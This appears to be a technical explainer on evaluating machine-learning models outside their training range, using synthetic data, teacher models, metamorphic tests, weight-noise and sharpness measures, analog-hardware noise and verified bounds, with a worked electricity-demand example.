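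The bound doesn't require correct synthetic answers. The proof uses the fact that if a synthetic point has loss a and a real point in the same area has loss b, then a − |a − b| is never more than b. So even when the synthetic answers are wrong, F − ε can't exceed the average loss on the real test points, weighted by the number of synthetic points around each. In effect, the synthetic points mainly reweight the real test set, so they can't reveal a failure that the real points don't already show.

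The bound can still be useful when the test set is unrepresentative. The researchers took three standard datasets in which the rarer class makes up 12 to 24 per cent of the records, and drew test samples of 500 records in which it made up 40 per cent. They tested eight kinds of model on each dataset, and the bound was always below the true error, by about 0.002 to 0.045. For a decision tree on bank marketing data, the true error was 0.094 and the bound was 0.089. Resampling the skewed test set gave an estimate of 0.202, and the raw error on synthetic data was 0.243.

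In these main tests, the generator had trained on the large set of records that also supplied the true error. A real tester would lack this advantage, so the researchers also trained generators on less data. With the smallest training set, the raw synthetic error of a neural network on the bank data rose to between 0.355 and 0.465, depending on the generator, while its true error was 0.105. The bound stayed between 0.083 and 0.093, as expected if it depends mainly on the real points.

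For a safety decision, a lower bound on a model's error is less useful than an upper bound, because it shows that the model is at least this bad but not that it is good enough. The paper also gives an upper bound, but it includes a distance between the real and synthetic distributions that a tester can't compute. The method also doesn't reach ranges missing from the real data. It keeps each synthetic point no farther from a real point than one of that point's near neighbours, so the town would learn nothing about 40 °C.

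### Another model as teacher

A tester can train a second model, a teacher, and use its predictions as the reference answers. Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2025) used this method to label synthetic training data in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data. They searched with genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and combines formulas and keeps the better ones.

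The researchers selected the 10% of training points in the sparsest parts of the data. They made new inputs by adding noise with a standard deviation 0.3 times that of each variable to these points, and used the teacher model's predictions as the answers. They then trained a student model with and without these 200 to 300 extra points and compared its errors on the same test data. The teachers and students were neural networks, random forests and two versions of genetic programming, one that favoured simpler formulas and one that chose the lowest training error. The researchers preferred this method to SMOTE, which they thought might create unrealistic points when the output is a number.

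The extra points reduced the student's error outside the well-covered region in 52 of 96 combinations of teacher, student and dataset, only slightly more than half. Of these improvements, 43 were statistically significant. Some of the increases in error were large, and in the worst case, formulas from genetic programming made a neural network's error about five times as large.

The best teacher depended on the dataset. On the AF1 benchmark, learning from a neural network cut a forest's error by 53 per cent, while learning from a forest more than doubled a neural network's error. But on data about red wine, learning from the neural network raised the forest's error by 47 per cent, and learning from the forest cut the neural network's by 34 per cent. When the teacher and student were the same kind of model, the error usually changed by only a few per cent. This suggests that students learn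 the teacher's way of extrapolating, whether or not it is right. One combination, in which the lowest-error formulas taught the version that favoured simpler ones, helped on all six datasets.

The researchers could see the harm because they scored the students on the original test data. If they had scored them against the teacher's answers, the students that copied the teacher most closely would have scored best. The test was also fairly mild. In the town example, noise of this size has a standard deviation of 2.6 °C, so it would rarely push a 30 °C day past 35 °C.

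Using several teachers doesn't remove the problem. For the 40 °C day, the predictions of the tree, the network and the Gaussian process average 127.5. Their disagreement is a useful warning, but the true value is higher than all three predictions.

### When real and synthetic inputs do not overlap

Even if every reference answer is correct, a good score on synthetic inputs may not carry over to real ones. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, study binary classifiers and assume that every synthetic label is correct. They prove that if the real and synthetic supports don't overlap, a flexible enough family of models includes one that is almost perfect on synthetic inputs and almost always wrong on real ones. More synthetic data can't rule out such a model. The result holds even when the real and synthetic inputs are extremely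 close together, so a good realism score for the generator doesn't prevent this failure.

To see whether this could happen with real images, they used a model to caption 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears, then gave the captions to four modern image generators, which produced 32,200 synthetic images with similar content. A classifier could tell real and synthetic images apart almost perfectly, which suggests that the two supports barely overlap. The researchers then trained networks on correctly labelled synthetic images together with real photographs with swapped labels. These networks had error rates of up to 0.5 per cent on synthetic images and 99.25 per cent on real ones.

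Nobody would train a network that way by accident, so this result shows only what a synthetic score can't rule out. The researchers also trained 90 different networks normally, on synthetic images alone. These networks' errors on synthetic and real images rose and fell together, with an r² of up to 0.92. A synthetic test may therefore rank models usefully even when it gets the size of their errors wrong. For example, synthetic errors of 2, 4 and 6 per cent would correlate perfectly with real errors of 20, 30 and 40 per cent.

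This result may not extend to missing ranges, because each synthetic image was modelled on a real photograph. Odunlami and colleagues can restore a guarantee only by assuming that neither the model's predictions nor the true labels change quickly between nearby inputs.

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, study synthetic data for training and likewise find that a developer needs outside information to cover a new population. But to confirm that the synthetic data helped, the developer needs labelled data from the new population, and a lack of such data is often the reason for using synthetic data. They call this a circular dependency.

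Reference answers have the same problem, because the town needs a real reading at 40 °C to check the labels there. One such reading would show that the continued line is 12 units too low, but it would also test the model directly.

A small amount of real data can still help a lot. Kulynych and colleagues point out that developers often have hundreds of samples from the new population, enough to validate a model but not the thousands they would need to train one. The town could check its labelling method against a few 40 °C readings from a hotter town with similar buildings, then use the method to label combinations of heat, humidity and wind that those readings don't cover.

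### Simulators and physical laws

Some reference answers, such as the sums in the addition tests, don't depend on the training data. When a program renders a street scene, it can record where it placed each car. If a model is meant to replace a slow fluid simulation, the tester can run that simulation at a new setting and treat the output as correct, even though the simulation may not match a real fluid.

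For the town, an engineer could simulate how heat enters buildings and how much power the air conditioners need to remove it. Suppose the simulation gives 160 at 40 °C. The network then seems to be wrong by 7.5, which is much closer to its real error of 10 than the 2 estimated from the continued line. The simulation has an advantage because the laws of heat flow are the same at 40 °C as at 30 °C. It can also include changes that the readings don't show, such as every air conditioner reaching full power at 35 °C.

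But a simulation of demand also needs guesses about how many people own air conditioners and when they turn them on. The tester can compare the simulation with the real readings between 0 and 30 °C. If it is typically 3 units off there, a 2-unit difference between two models at 40 °C means little. Close agreement is weaker evidence if the engineer adjusted the simulation to fit those same readings, since a wrong formula with enough adjustable settings could fit them too.

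### Tests that need no correct answer

A tester without a reference answer may still know how the answers to two inputs should relate. A metamorphic test changes an input in a chosen way and checks whether the output changes as it should. For the town, demand must not fall as the temperature rises from 30 to 40 °C, but the Gaussian process's prediction falls from about 122.5 to 107.5. Even without knowing the demand at 40 °C, the tester can conclude that at least one of these predictions is wrong.

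The tree passes because its prediction stays at 122.5, even though that is 40 units too low. A stricter rule would require each extra degree to add at least as much demand as the one before. The tree fails this rule, and the network passes it despite still being 10 units off. Passing a metamorphic test is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, but failing one shows a fault in the model if the rule is true. At 40 °C the rule is an assumption, because demand could fall if factories closed in extreme heat, and the test would then count a correct prediction as a failure.

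*Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Saha, Aggarwal and Hans, 2021) presents AITEST, a tool that applies this idea to classifiers of tabular data. It generates realistic inputs but no labels. To test individual fairness, it makes pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender, and checks that both get the same decision. To test robustness, it makes a small change to an input and checks that the decision stays the same. It also calculates the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, for which a common threshold is 0.8. If a model approved 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio would be 0.6 and the model would fail.

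Users can change the ranges from which AITEST draws its inputs. In one example, salaries in the data run from 2,000 to 30,000, and the user asks for salaries between 5,000 and 50,000 for women. AITEST then applies the same checks to salaries above the 30,000 maximum in the data.

AITEST spreads its inputs widely by fitting a decision tree that imitates the model and generating equal numbers of inputs for each leaf. This can overstate how well a test covers a range missing from the training data. In the town, a 31 °C day and a 40 °C day would fall in the same outermost leaf, so the tool could count that leaf as covered without testing any day hotter than 31 °C.

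Some relations are exact enough to supply the missing answer. If 52 + 47 was withheld from a language model's training data, the tester can get the answer by adding 1 to the answer for 51 + 47. In the spinning-wafer simulations, a faster wafer mainly scales up the flow, so a tester could estimate the flow at a new speed by scaling the flow at a familiar one. There is no such rule for the town's electricity demand. The tester knows that demand should be higher on a hotter day, but not by how much.

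## Adding noise to the weights and measuring the change in accuracy

A weight-noise test changes the network's weights instead of its inputs, so it can use ordinary held-out data and needs no new reference answers. It works best for predicting how a network will perform on hardware that stores its weights imprecisely.

### The procedure

The tester first chooses a fixed set of inputs with known answers and a series of noise levels σ, then takes these steps.

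1. Save a copy of the trained weights and score the network without noise.
2. For each weight, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add it to the weight.
3. Score the noisy network on the whole set of inputs.
4. Restore the saved weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random numbers, perhaps 30 times, then move on to the next noise level.
6. Plot the mean score at each noise level, together with the spread across the draws.

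If the tester skips step 4, the noise accumulates, and by the thirtieth draw its standard deviation is about 5.5 times the intended one. In step 3, the tester has to use the same draw for the whole set of inputs, so that it represents one damaged copy of the network. Suppose half of the damaged copies would score 90 per cent and the other half 50 per cent. Drawing new noise for every input would give about 70 per cent each time and hide the difference between the copies.

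A network for the town's electricity demand is small enough to test by hand. The version that joins points on the demand curve 5 degrees apart is

f(t) = 122.5 − 2.5t + r(t − 5) + r(t − 10) + r(t − 15) + r(t − 20) + r(t − 25)

where r is the ReLU function, r(z) = max(0, z). The noise goes on six weights, which are the −2.5 and the five 1s that multiply the r terms. Without noise, the mean squared error between 0 and 30 °C is 0.21. Noise with σ = 0.1 raises it to 6.3 on average, so a typical error grows from about 0.5 units to 2.5.

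### The expected rise in loss

For small noise, the tester can calculate the average rise in loss without drawing any random numbers. If δ is the list of changes to the weights, the loss L after the change is approximately

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss in weight i. H is the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives, and its diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ are the curvatures in each weight. Each δᵢ averages zero, so the slope terms vanish. The changes are independent, so δᵢδⱼ also averages zero unless i and j are the same weight, in which case it averages σ². This leaves

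expected rise in loss ≈ (σ²/2) Σ Hᵢᵢ

The sum of the curvatures is called the trace of the Hessian. In the town's network, it is 1,225 for the six weights, so the expected rise at σ = 0.1 is 0.005 × 1,225, or 6.1. This is exactly the increase from 0.21 to 6.3, because squared error is a quadratic function of these weights. In most networks, the formula holds only for small noise, where doubling σ roughly quadruples the rise.

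The formula applies to the loss, not to accuracy, which changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. A small amount of noise can therefore raise the loss without changing accuracy.

Instead of adding random noise, a tester can search for the most harmful change to the weights of a given size. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, the worst change of length ρ raises the loss by about (ρ²/2) times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the most sensitive direction. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives versions of this result and the one for random changes.

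Random noise and the worst-case change of the same length can give very different results. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, one with a curvature of 100 and the rest with a curvature of 0.01. Random noise with σ = 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.0055 on average. This noise typically has length 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.32. The worst change of that length moves only the sensitive weight and raises the loss by about 5, roughly 900 times as much, if the quadratic approximation still holds for a change that large. Random noise is the better model of manufacturing errors, which don't depend on how sensitive each weight is. The worst case matters more when someone may tamper with the weights deliberately or when the kind of error is unknown.

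### How many inputs and how many draws

An accuracy score from a limited number of inputs has sampling error even without noise in the weights. At 90 per cent accuracy on 1,000 inputs, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the tester scored the original and noisy networks on different inputs, a fall from 90 to 89 per cent could easily be due to chance.

Testing the original and noisy models on the same inputs measures the change in accuracy more precisely than using separate inputs, because only the answers that change affect the difference. Suppose that on 1,000 inputs, noise makes 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 2 points, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. With a separate set of 1,000 inputs for each model, the standard error would be 1.4 points.

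Drawing the noise at random adds another source of error to the measured average accuracy. If accuracy varies between draws with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the mean of 30 draws has a standard error of about 0.55 points. More draws reduce this error but not the error from testing on only 1,000 inputs. A manufacturer also needs to know how much accuracy varies between draws, because each device has its own weight errors and some devices can be very inaccurate even when the average is good.

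### Absolute, proportional and layer-by-layer noise

The procedure above uses absolute noise, which has the same standard deviation for every weight. Other tests scale the noise to the weights. If Z is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the common choices are

absolute: w + σZ

proportional: w(1 + σZ)

scaled to the layer: w + σsZ

where s is the standard deviation of the weights in the same layer. A noise level means little unless the tester also says which formula it belongs to. For the town's network, proportional noise with σ = 0.1 raises the mean squared error by 21.9 instead of 6.1, because the noise on the weight of −2.5 is now 2.5 times as large. Proportional noise also leaves any weight of exactly zero unchanged.

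With any of these formulas, the tester can add noise to one layer at a time to find where the network is most sensitive, but this takes many more runs. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (2026), Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues did this with LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes pictures and text as input, to compare its picture-naming mistakes with those of 88 people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They combined 40 layers, 10 proportions of the units in a layer, 10 noise levels, 185 pictures and 50 random draws, for a total of 37 million naming attempts. Results from the odd-numbered and even-numbered draws had a correlation above 0.998, so 50 draws were more than enough for estimating averages.

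The noise was proportional to each weight and very strong, with σ between 1.1 and 2.0, which changes the sign of between 18 and 31 per cent of the affected weights. The mildest settings lowered the share of correct names by only 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because they affected just a tenth of the units in a single layer. Noise levels from a test of one layer are therefore not comparable with those from a test of the whole network.

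### Why the scale of the weights matters

A more basic problem with absolute noise is that two networks can compute the same function and get different results from the test. Take a network with one ReLU unit that computes a·r(bx). With a = 1 and b = 1, it returns x for any positive x and 0 otherwise. With a = 0.1 and b = 10, it returns the same values, because multiplying a ReLU unit's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and a = 0.1 cancels that increase.

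Now add noise with σ = 0.1 to both weights. Changing a by δₐ and b by δ_b changes the output by about (bδₐ + aδ_b)x, which has a standard deviation of

0.1x√(a² + b²)

This is 0.14x for the first network and 1.0x for the second. The test makes the second network look seven times as sensitive, although the two original networks give the same output for every input.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this kind of rescaling to criticise flatness in general. A trained network is flat if its loss rises little when its weights change, and sharp if the loss rises a lot. Some researchers had proposed that flat networks generalise better. Dinh and colleagues examined three measures of flatness and found that rescaling undermines all of them in ReLU networks.

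The first measure of flatness is the volume of the connected region around the trained weights in which the loss stays within a small amount of its trained value. In the example, every pair of positive weights with ab = 1 computes the same function. These pairs form an infinitely long curve, and the region around it has infinite area. The volume is also infinite in larger ReLU networks, so all trained ReLU networks are equally flat by this measure.

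Another measure is the curvature of the loss, either the largest curvature in any direction or the trace of the Hessian. Rescaling the weights can make both arbitrarily large without changing the function. In the example, with squared error, the second network's trace is 50 times the first's.

The last measure is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the trained weights. A layer can be shrunk until the norm of its weights is less than that distance, and the next layer enlarged to keep the network's outputs the same. A change within the allowed distance can then set the whole shrunken layer to zero, which makes the network return the same answer for every input.

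These results show what rescaling could do rather than what usually happens in training. Weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights, tends to keep layers in balance, since for a fixed product ab, a² + b² is smallest when a and b are equal. Dinh and colleagues also accept that, among networks trained in standard ways, those that generalise well have tended to be flatter. But a tester can't assume that networks trained in different ways have weights of the same scale. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, repeats the warning about simple measures of sharpness.

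### Adaptive sharpness

The repair is to scale the noise to each weight. Adaptive sharpness, which *ASAM* (2021) builds into a training method, measures the rise in loss under changes of this kind. In the average version that Andriushchenko and colleagues define, each weight w receives noise with a standard deviation of ρ|w|. This is the proportional noise described above, with ρ in place of σ. For small noise, the expected rise is

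(ρ²/2) Σ Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

In the one-unit example, the curvature in a is proportional to b², so multiplying it by a² gives a value proportional to a²b². Multiplying the curvature in b by b² gives the same result. Since ab = 1 in both networks, they now have the same sharpness, and noise of 10 per cent changes the output of each by about 0.14x. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this correction also works for the main forms of rescaling in modern image networks, including those with normalisation layers and, almost exactly, vision transformers.

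In the worst-case version, the tester searches for the most harmful change to the weights within a limit, such as no weight moving by more than a fraction ρ of its own size. The search uses the gradient of the loss to make the change more harmful step by step, and about 20 steps were typically enough.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the size of a classifier's scores. If a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its last layer by 10 makes it more confident without changing the classes it predicts. Its cross-entropy loss, which penalises low confidence in the correct class, moves closer to zero, and so does the sharpness. To correct for this, Andriushchenko and colleagues also divide the scores for each input by their standard deviation across the classes. A tester who measures accuracy doesn't need this correction, because multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change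 which one is highest.

They also compare only networks with the same architecture, measured on the same training points. This is sensible for any weight-noise test, since other differences between networks can affect the result. Even then, a flatter network isn't necessarily better. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that regularisation can produce the best-performing models while making them sharper.

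### Wide networks can look steadier

The effect of weight noise on accuracy can depend on a network's width, the number of units in each layer. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image networks from different starting weights and measured the distance between the trained weights in each pair. They then moved one network's weights the same distance in a random direction. This reduced accuracy in narrow networks, but the loss became negligible after a modest increase in width.

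Ito and colleagues attribute this to how they set the noise. The total length of the change to the weights hardly grew with width, so each weight moved less in a wide network, which has many more of them. The result is therefore weak evidence that wide networks tolerate errors of a given size in each weight.

Widening a network can make it look steadier, less steady or no different, depending on how the noise is scaled. As a rough calculation, suppose every layer becomes 16 times as wide and the units' outputs keep their usual size. Each unit then adds up 16 times as many noisy terms. With fixed absolute noise on each weight, this multiplies the noise reaching a unit by √16 = 4. If the noise instead has a fixed total length, it is spread over 256 times as many weights between two layers, so the noise on each weight falls to a sixteenth and the noise reaching a unit falls to a quarter. With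 proportional noise, the noise reaching a unit stays the same if the weights are a quarter of their former size, as they often are in wider networks.

### Errors in analog hardware

In hardware tests, testers can use measurements of the device to choose the scale of the noise. Analog in-memory chips store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell and multiply by passing currents through the cells. The chip can't set each conductance exactly, and the conductances drift over time, so the network runs with slightly wrong weights. A weight-noise test simulates these errors.

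*Benchmarking Inference Performance of Deep Learning Models on Analog Devices* (Fagbohungbe and Qian, 2020) tested well-known image classifiers in simulation, with noise scaled to the standard deviation of each layer's weights. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with noise in all layers.

| Network | No noise | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
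| ResNet50 | 93% | 92% | 89% | 69% | 24% |
| ShuffleNet | 89% | 12% | 6% | 1% | 1% |

(Figures this high suggest that an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses.)

Without noise, the accuracies of the three networks were within 4 points of each other. Fagbohungbe and Qian attribute the large differences under noise to the number of weights, which is about 138 million in VGG16, 26 million in ResNet50 and 2 million in ShuffleNet. Three networks are too few to establish this, because they also differ in design. ResNet50 and ShuffleNet contain many batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals using stored averages and variances, while VGG16 apparently has none. If the noise also changed those stored values, that could have caused much of the loss in accuracy.

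They also added noise to one layer of ResNet50 at a time. Later layers generally tolerated it better than earlier ones, but the results for individual layers varied greatly between random seeds, so a ranking of layers from a single seed is unreliable. Averaged over these single-layer tests, deeper ResNets lost less accuracy than shallower ones. This doesn't show that a deeper network is safer on a chip, where every layer has errors at once.

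Newer studies base the noise on measurements or models of the devices. *ASSERT* (2026) fits its noise to data from several physical chips and finds that the variance depends on the size of the weight. It also adds separate noise to the result of each multiplication. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses programming noise that depends on the weight and the largest weight. Adding equal absolute noise to every weight would model such chips poorly.

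*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of language model under this type of noise. An autoregressive model such as Llama-3-8B writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can't revise it afterwards. A diffusion language model such as LLaDA-8B starts with masked text and fills it in over many rounds, usually starting with its highest-confidence predictions. The paper's noise model gives the noise on a weight w a standard deviation of k|w| + c, where k and c are constants. With k and c fitted to measured errors, this noise model matched the distribution of those errors far better than plain Gaussian noise did. The large simulations dropped c, making the standard deviation proportional to |w|, and kept each noise draw fixed for a whole benchmark to represent one programmed device.

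The models also ran partly on a cluster of 16 analog chips, with noise equivalent to σ = 0.15. The chips did the main multiplications and digital hardware did the rest. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.8 to 51.2 per cent for Llama-3-8B and from 70.2 to 62.8 per cent for LLaDA-8B, so a developer choosing by accuracy without noise would have picked the less accurate model for this hardware.

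If the chip test used all 1,319 questions, the standard error of each score would be at most about 1.4 points, so the gap of 11.6 points is too large to come from the choice of questions. But one cluster provides roughly one random sample of hardware errors, and the two models also differ in their training and in the number of worked examples in their prompts. The simulations also showed an advantage for diffusion models, with two of them averaging 20 to 45 points above two autoregressive models on each of the eight benchmarks at σ = 0.3. In a closely matched pair with 125 million weights each, the chips raised the diffusion model's loss by 0.19 per cent and the autoregressive model's by 0.75 per cent.

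Feng and colleagues considered two explanations. One was that errors average out over the many rounds, but drawing new noise in every round gave no systematic advantage over keeping the same noise. The other was that a diffusion model can leave an uncertain token open until it has more context. When they forced a small model to fix a token in the first round, the later mismatch was 0.835, compared with 0.265 when they waited until round 8. Increasing the number of rounds from 64 to 512 also cut LLaDA-8B's relative loss of accuracy from 40.4 to 3.9 per cent, although each answer then took 5.6 seconds instead of 0.7.

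### Guaranteed bounds

An untested combination of weight errors might still change the model's answer, even after many random draws. A guaranteed bound covers every combination up to a stated size. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) derives such bounds for the margin, the amount by which one class's score exceeds another's.

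The simplest bound applies when only the last layer's weights have errors. If no weight changes by more than ε, the leading class's margin over a rival changes by at most 2εS, where S is the sum of the absolute values of the previous layer's outputs. The factor of 2 is there because the errors can lower the leading class's score by up to εS and raise the rival's by the same amount. If 50 units each output 1, S is 50, so a class with a margin of 3 stays ahead for any ε below 3/(2 × 50) = 0.03.

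Random noise usually does much less damage than this worst-case bound allows. With a standard deviation of 0.03 on each weight, the margin in the example typically changes by 0.3, a tenth of the lead.

For errors in an earlier layer, the bound also includes the maximum factor by which each later layer could amplify them. It multiplies these factors together, so it can become much larger than any change that could actually happen. Tsai and colleagues also give bounds for errors in several or all layers, which add up the effects of each layer.

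ModelStar, part of the verification software NNV, tracks the whole set of values that each layer could produce, which usually gives tighter results. VeriVITAL's *Weight Perturbation (ModelStar)*, a tutorial for the software, compares it with the method of Tsai and colleagues and a 2020 method by Weng and colleagues on a network for handwritten digits with five hidden layers. The table shows how many of 100 images each method could guarantee when one layer's weights had errors. Error sizes are given as a share of that layer's weight range (its largest weight minus its smallest).

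| Layer and size of errors | ModelStar | Weng et al. | Tsai et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth hidden layer, 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Fourth hidden layer, 0.2% | 69 | 13 | 0 |
| Fifth hidden layer, 0.2% | 92 | 41 | 12 |
| Output layer, 1.0% | 83 | 83 | 83 |

The network may still classify the images without a guarantee correctly. For instance, some of the 31 in the second row may lack a guarantee only because the calculation was too coarse.

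These percentages apply directly to quantization, which rounds a network's weights to fewer bits to save memory. Rounding to n bits divides the weight range into 2ⁿ steps and moves each weight by at most half a step, or 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of the range. For 8 bits this is about 0.2 per cent. VeriVITAL concludes that all 100 images stay correctly classified if the output layer is rounded to 7 bits, or if either the fourth or the fifth hidden layer is rounded to 9 bits.

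A tester who knows exactly how the software rounds can round the weights and score the network again. Guarantees are more useful for errors that nobody can predict, such as hardware faults. The comparison covers only errors in one layer of one small network, and VeriVITAL notes that fewer images can be guaranteed when several layers have errors at once.

*NNV3* (2026), which describes the latest version of the software, explains that ModelStar can allow for uncertain inputs and uncertain weights at the same time. In principle, such a calculation could bound a network's predictions for every temperature from 30 to 40 °C and every permitted weight error, but the town would still not know the true demand.

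### Combining weight noise with out-of-range inputs

A tester can combine both kinds of test by measuring the accuracy of the original network and its noisy copies on two sets of inputs, one inside the training range and one outside it. The tester should use the same noisy copies for both sets, so that differences between random draws of noise don't affect the comparison. If the out-of-range inputs are synthetic, the in-range inputs should come from the same generator, to help separate the generator's flaws from the effect of leaving the training range.

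The table gives the mean squared errors for the town's network, with absolute noise of σ = 0.1 on its six weights.

| | 0 to 30 °C | 40 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.2 | 225 |
| Noisy weights | 6.3 | 275 |

Without noise, the network predicts 147.5 at 40 °C, which is 15 units too low and gives the squared error of 225. Noise adds about 6 to the error in range and 50 at 40 °C, because the weights multiply larger numbers on a hotter day. But it multiplies the error by 30 in range and by only 1.2 at 40 °C. The network therefore appears more sensitive to noise at 40 °C when measured by the difference in error but less sensitive when measured by the ratio, so a tester should report all four errors.

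Noise would raise the squared error by the same 50 even if the reference answer were wrong. The network's squared error would appear to be 9 without noise and 59 with it if the reference were the continued line's value of 150.5. The noise scatters the predictions evenly around 147.5, and the rise measures only that scatter. (Noise in several layers can also shift the average prediction, and then the rise does depend on the reference answer.) A tester can therefore measure how noise affects predictions at 40 °C without knowing the true demand.

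Networks with the same in-range scores can have very different errors outside the range. A second network, for example, adds one term, 1.5r(t − 30), to the town's network. The new unit outputs zero up to 30 °C, so neither its weight nor any noise in that weight affects predictions there. Both networks therefore have an in-range error of 0.2 without noise and 6.3 with it, and their errors would match at every other noise level too. At 40 °C, the new network correctly predicts 162.5 without noise, and its error with noise is 51. The old network's errors there are 225 without noise and 275 with it.

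## Whether steadiness under weight noise predicts behaviour out of range

The town's two networks had the same errors between 0 and 30 °C at every noise level, but only one was right at 40 °C. So a network that stays accurate under weight noise can still be wrong out of range. Steadiness could be a useful sign, though, if steadier networks usually do better on unfamiliar data. Researchers mostly discuss this in terms of flat and sharp minima, an idea that *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) traces to a 1994 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary held-out data, and the studies that used shifted data have conflicting results.

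### Why a flat minimum might help

The loss on a dataset depends on the network's weights, so it forms a surface with a height for every setting of them. Training settles near a low point of the surface for the training data. Data from elsewhere give a different surface, and the argument for flatness assumes that this is the old surface moved slightly to one side. If it moves by a distance s, the loss of a network at the old minimum rises by about

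½hs²

where h is the curvature in that direction. For s = 0.1, the rise is 0.01 if the curvature is 2 and 1 if it is 200, so the flatter network suffers much less.

The assumption that the surface keeps its shape is the weak step in this argument. The town's second network has a weight of 1.5 on the term r(t − 30). For readings up to 30 °C that term is zero, so the surface is flat along that weight, with a curvature of 0. On a 40 °C day the curvature is 2 × 10² = 200, which can't result from moving a flat surface sideways.

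### Training for flatness

The best support for the argument comes from *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021), which trained networks on images from several sources and tested them on an unseen source. In the PACS benchmark, for example, the sources are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Each network trains on three sources and is tested on the fourth.

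SWAD averages the network's weights from every training step between the point where the validation loss stops improving and the point where it is clearly rising. An older method averages fewer than ten snapshots of the weights. Ordinary training tends to stop at the edge of a flat region of the loss, and the average lies nearer the centre. The table shows accuracy on the unseen source, in per cent.

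| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 86.6 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 68.7 | 70.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 48.6 | 50.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 43.6 | 46.5 |
| Average | 63.3 | 65.3 | 66.9 |

The researchers checked whether these networks were flatter by moving the weights a fixed distance in 100 random directions and averaging the rise in loss, which is a form of weight-noise test. The loss rose less for SWAD than for ordinary training or two other flatness-seeking methods. They also found that Mixup and CutMix, which improve ordinary accuracy without aiming at flatness, did not help on unseen sources. This makes flatness a more credible explanation for the gain.

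Flatness is not the only possible explanation, though. Averaging the weights also combines many versions of the network, and the average is timed to exclude overfitted ones. Either could improve accuracy on new sources. The experiment also compares training methods, whereas a tester usually has finished networks and wants to know which to trust.

Cha and colleagues offer a theorem as well. It holds with a chosen probability and has the form

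loss on the new source < worst training loss within distance γ of the weights + ½ × divergence + allowance for sample size

A flat minimum keeps the worst loss at nearby weights small. The divergence measures how much the old and new distributions differ. If they don't overlap, as with the town's readings and a test made up of 40 °C days, half the divergence equals 1, which is the largest loss the theorem covers. Like Zhao and colleagues' bound for reasoning tasks, the theorem then doesn't rule out any error, however flat the minimum is.

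The allowance for sample size is a problem even for mild shifts, because it grows with the number of weights. With 23 million weights, 10,000 training images and a γ one tenth as wide as the region that the weights may occupy, one part of the allowance is about 73. The theorem is therefore a reason to try training for flatness, but it can't guarantee that a particular network will perform well outside the range of its training data.

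### Flatness and data augmentation

Developers often use data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training images under the original labels. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) explain the benefits of augmentation through flatness. They start from the fact that a small change to a weight can have the same effect as a small change to the input. If a model computes 2t from a temperature t, raising the weight from 2 to 2.1 adds 2 to its output at 20 °C, and so does raising the temperature to 21 °C. A model that stays accurate when every training input changes a little should therefore also stay accurate when its weights change a little.

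By this reasoning, augmentation flattens a network if the altered copies closely surround each original. Yoo and Yoon use the bound from *SWAD* to argue that the flatter network does better on shifted data, but their version of the bound still contains the divergence term.

They tested five kinds of augmentation. The table gives one of their three flatness measures, LPF, which averages the loss over nearby weights and is lower for flatter networks. It also gives the error on corrupted images, such as blurred ones, and the accuracy on PACS.

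| Augmentation | LPF on CIFAR-10 | Error on corrupted CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 30.5% | 79.8% |
| AugMix | 0.52 | 15.2% | 82.1% |
| RandAugment | 0.46 | 19.7% | 83.4% |
| PixMix | 0.37 | 10.6% | 79.5% |
| DeepAug | 0.71 | 31.9% | 64.4% |
| StyleAug | 1.14 | 30.5% | 83.7% |

The results on corrupted images mostly fit the theory. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix produce some copies very close to the originals, and they gave the flattest networks and the lowest errors. DeepAug is an exception, since it lowered LPF but slightly raised the error.

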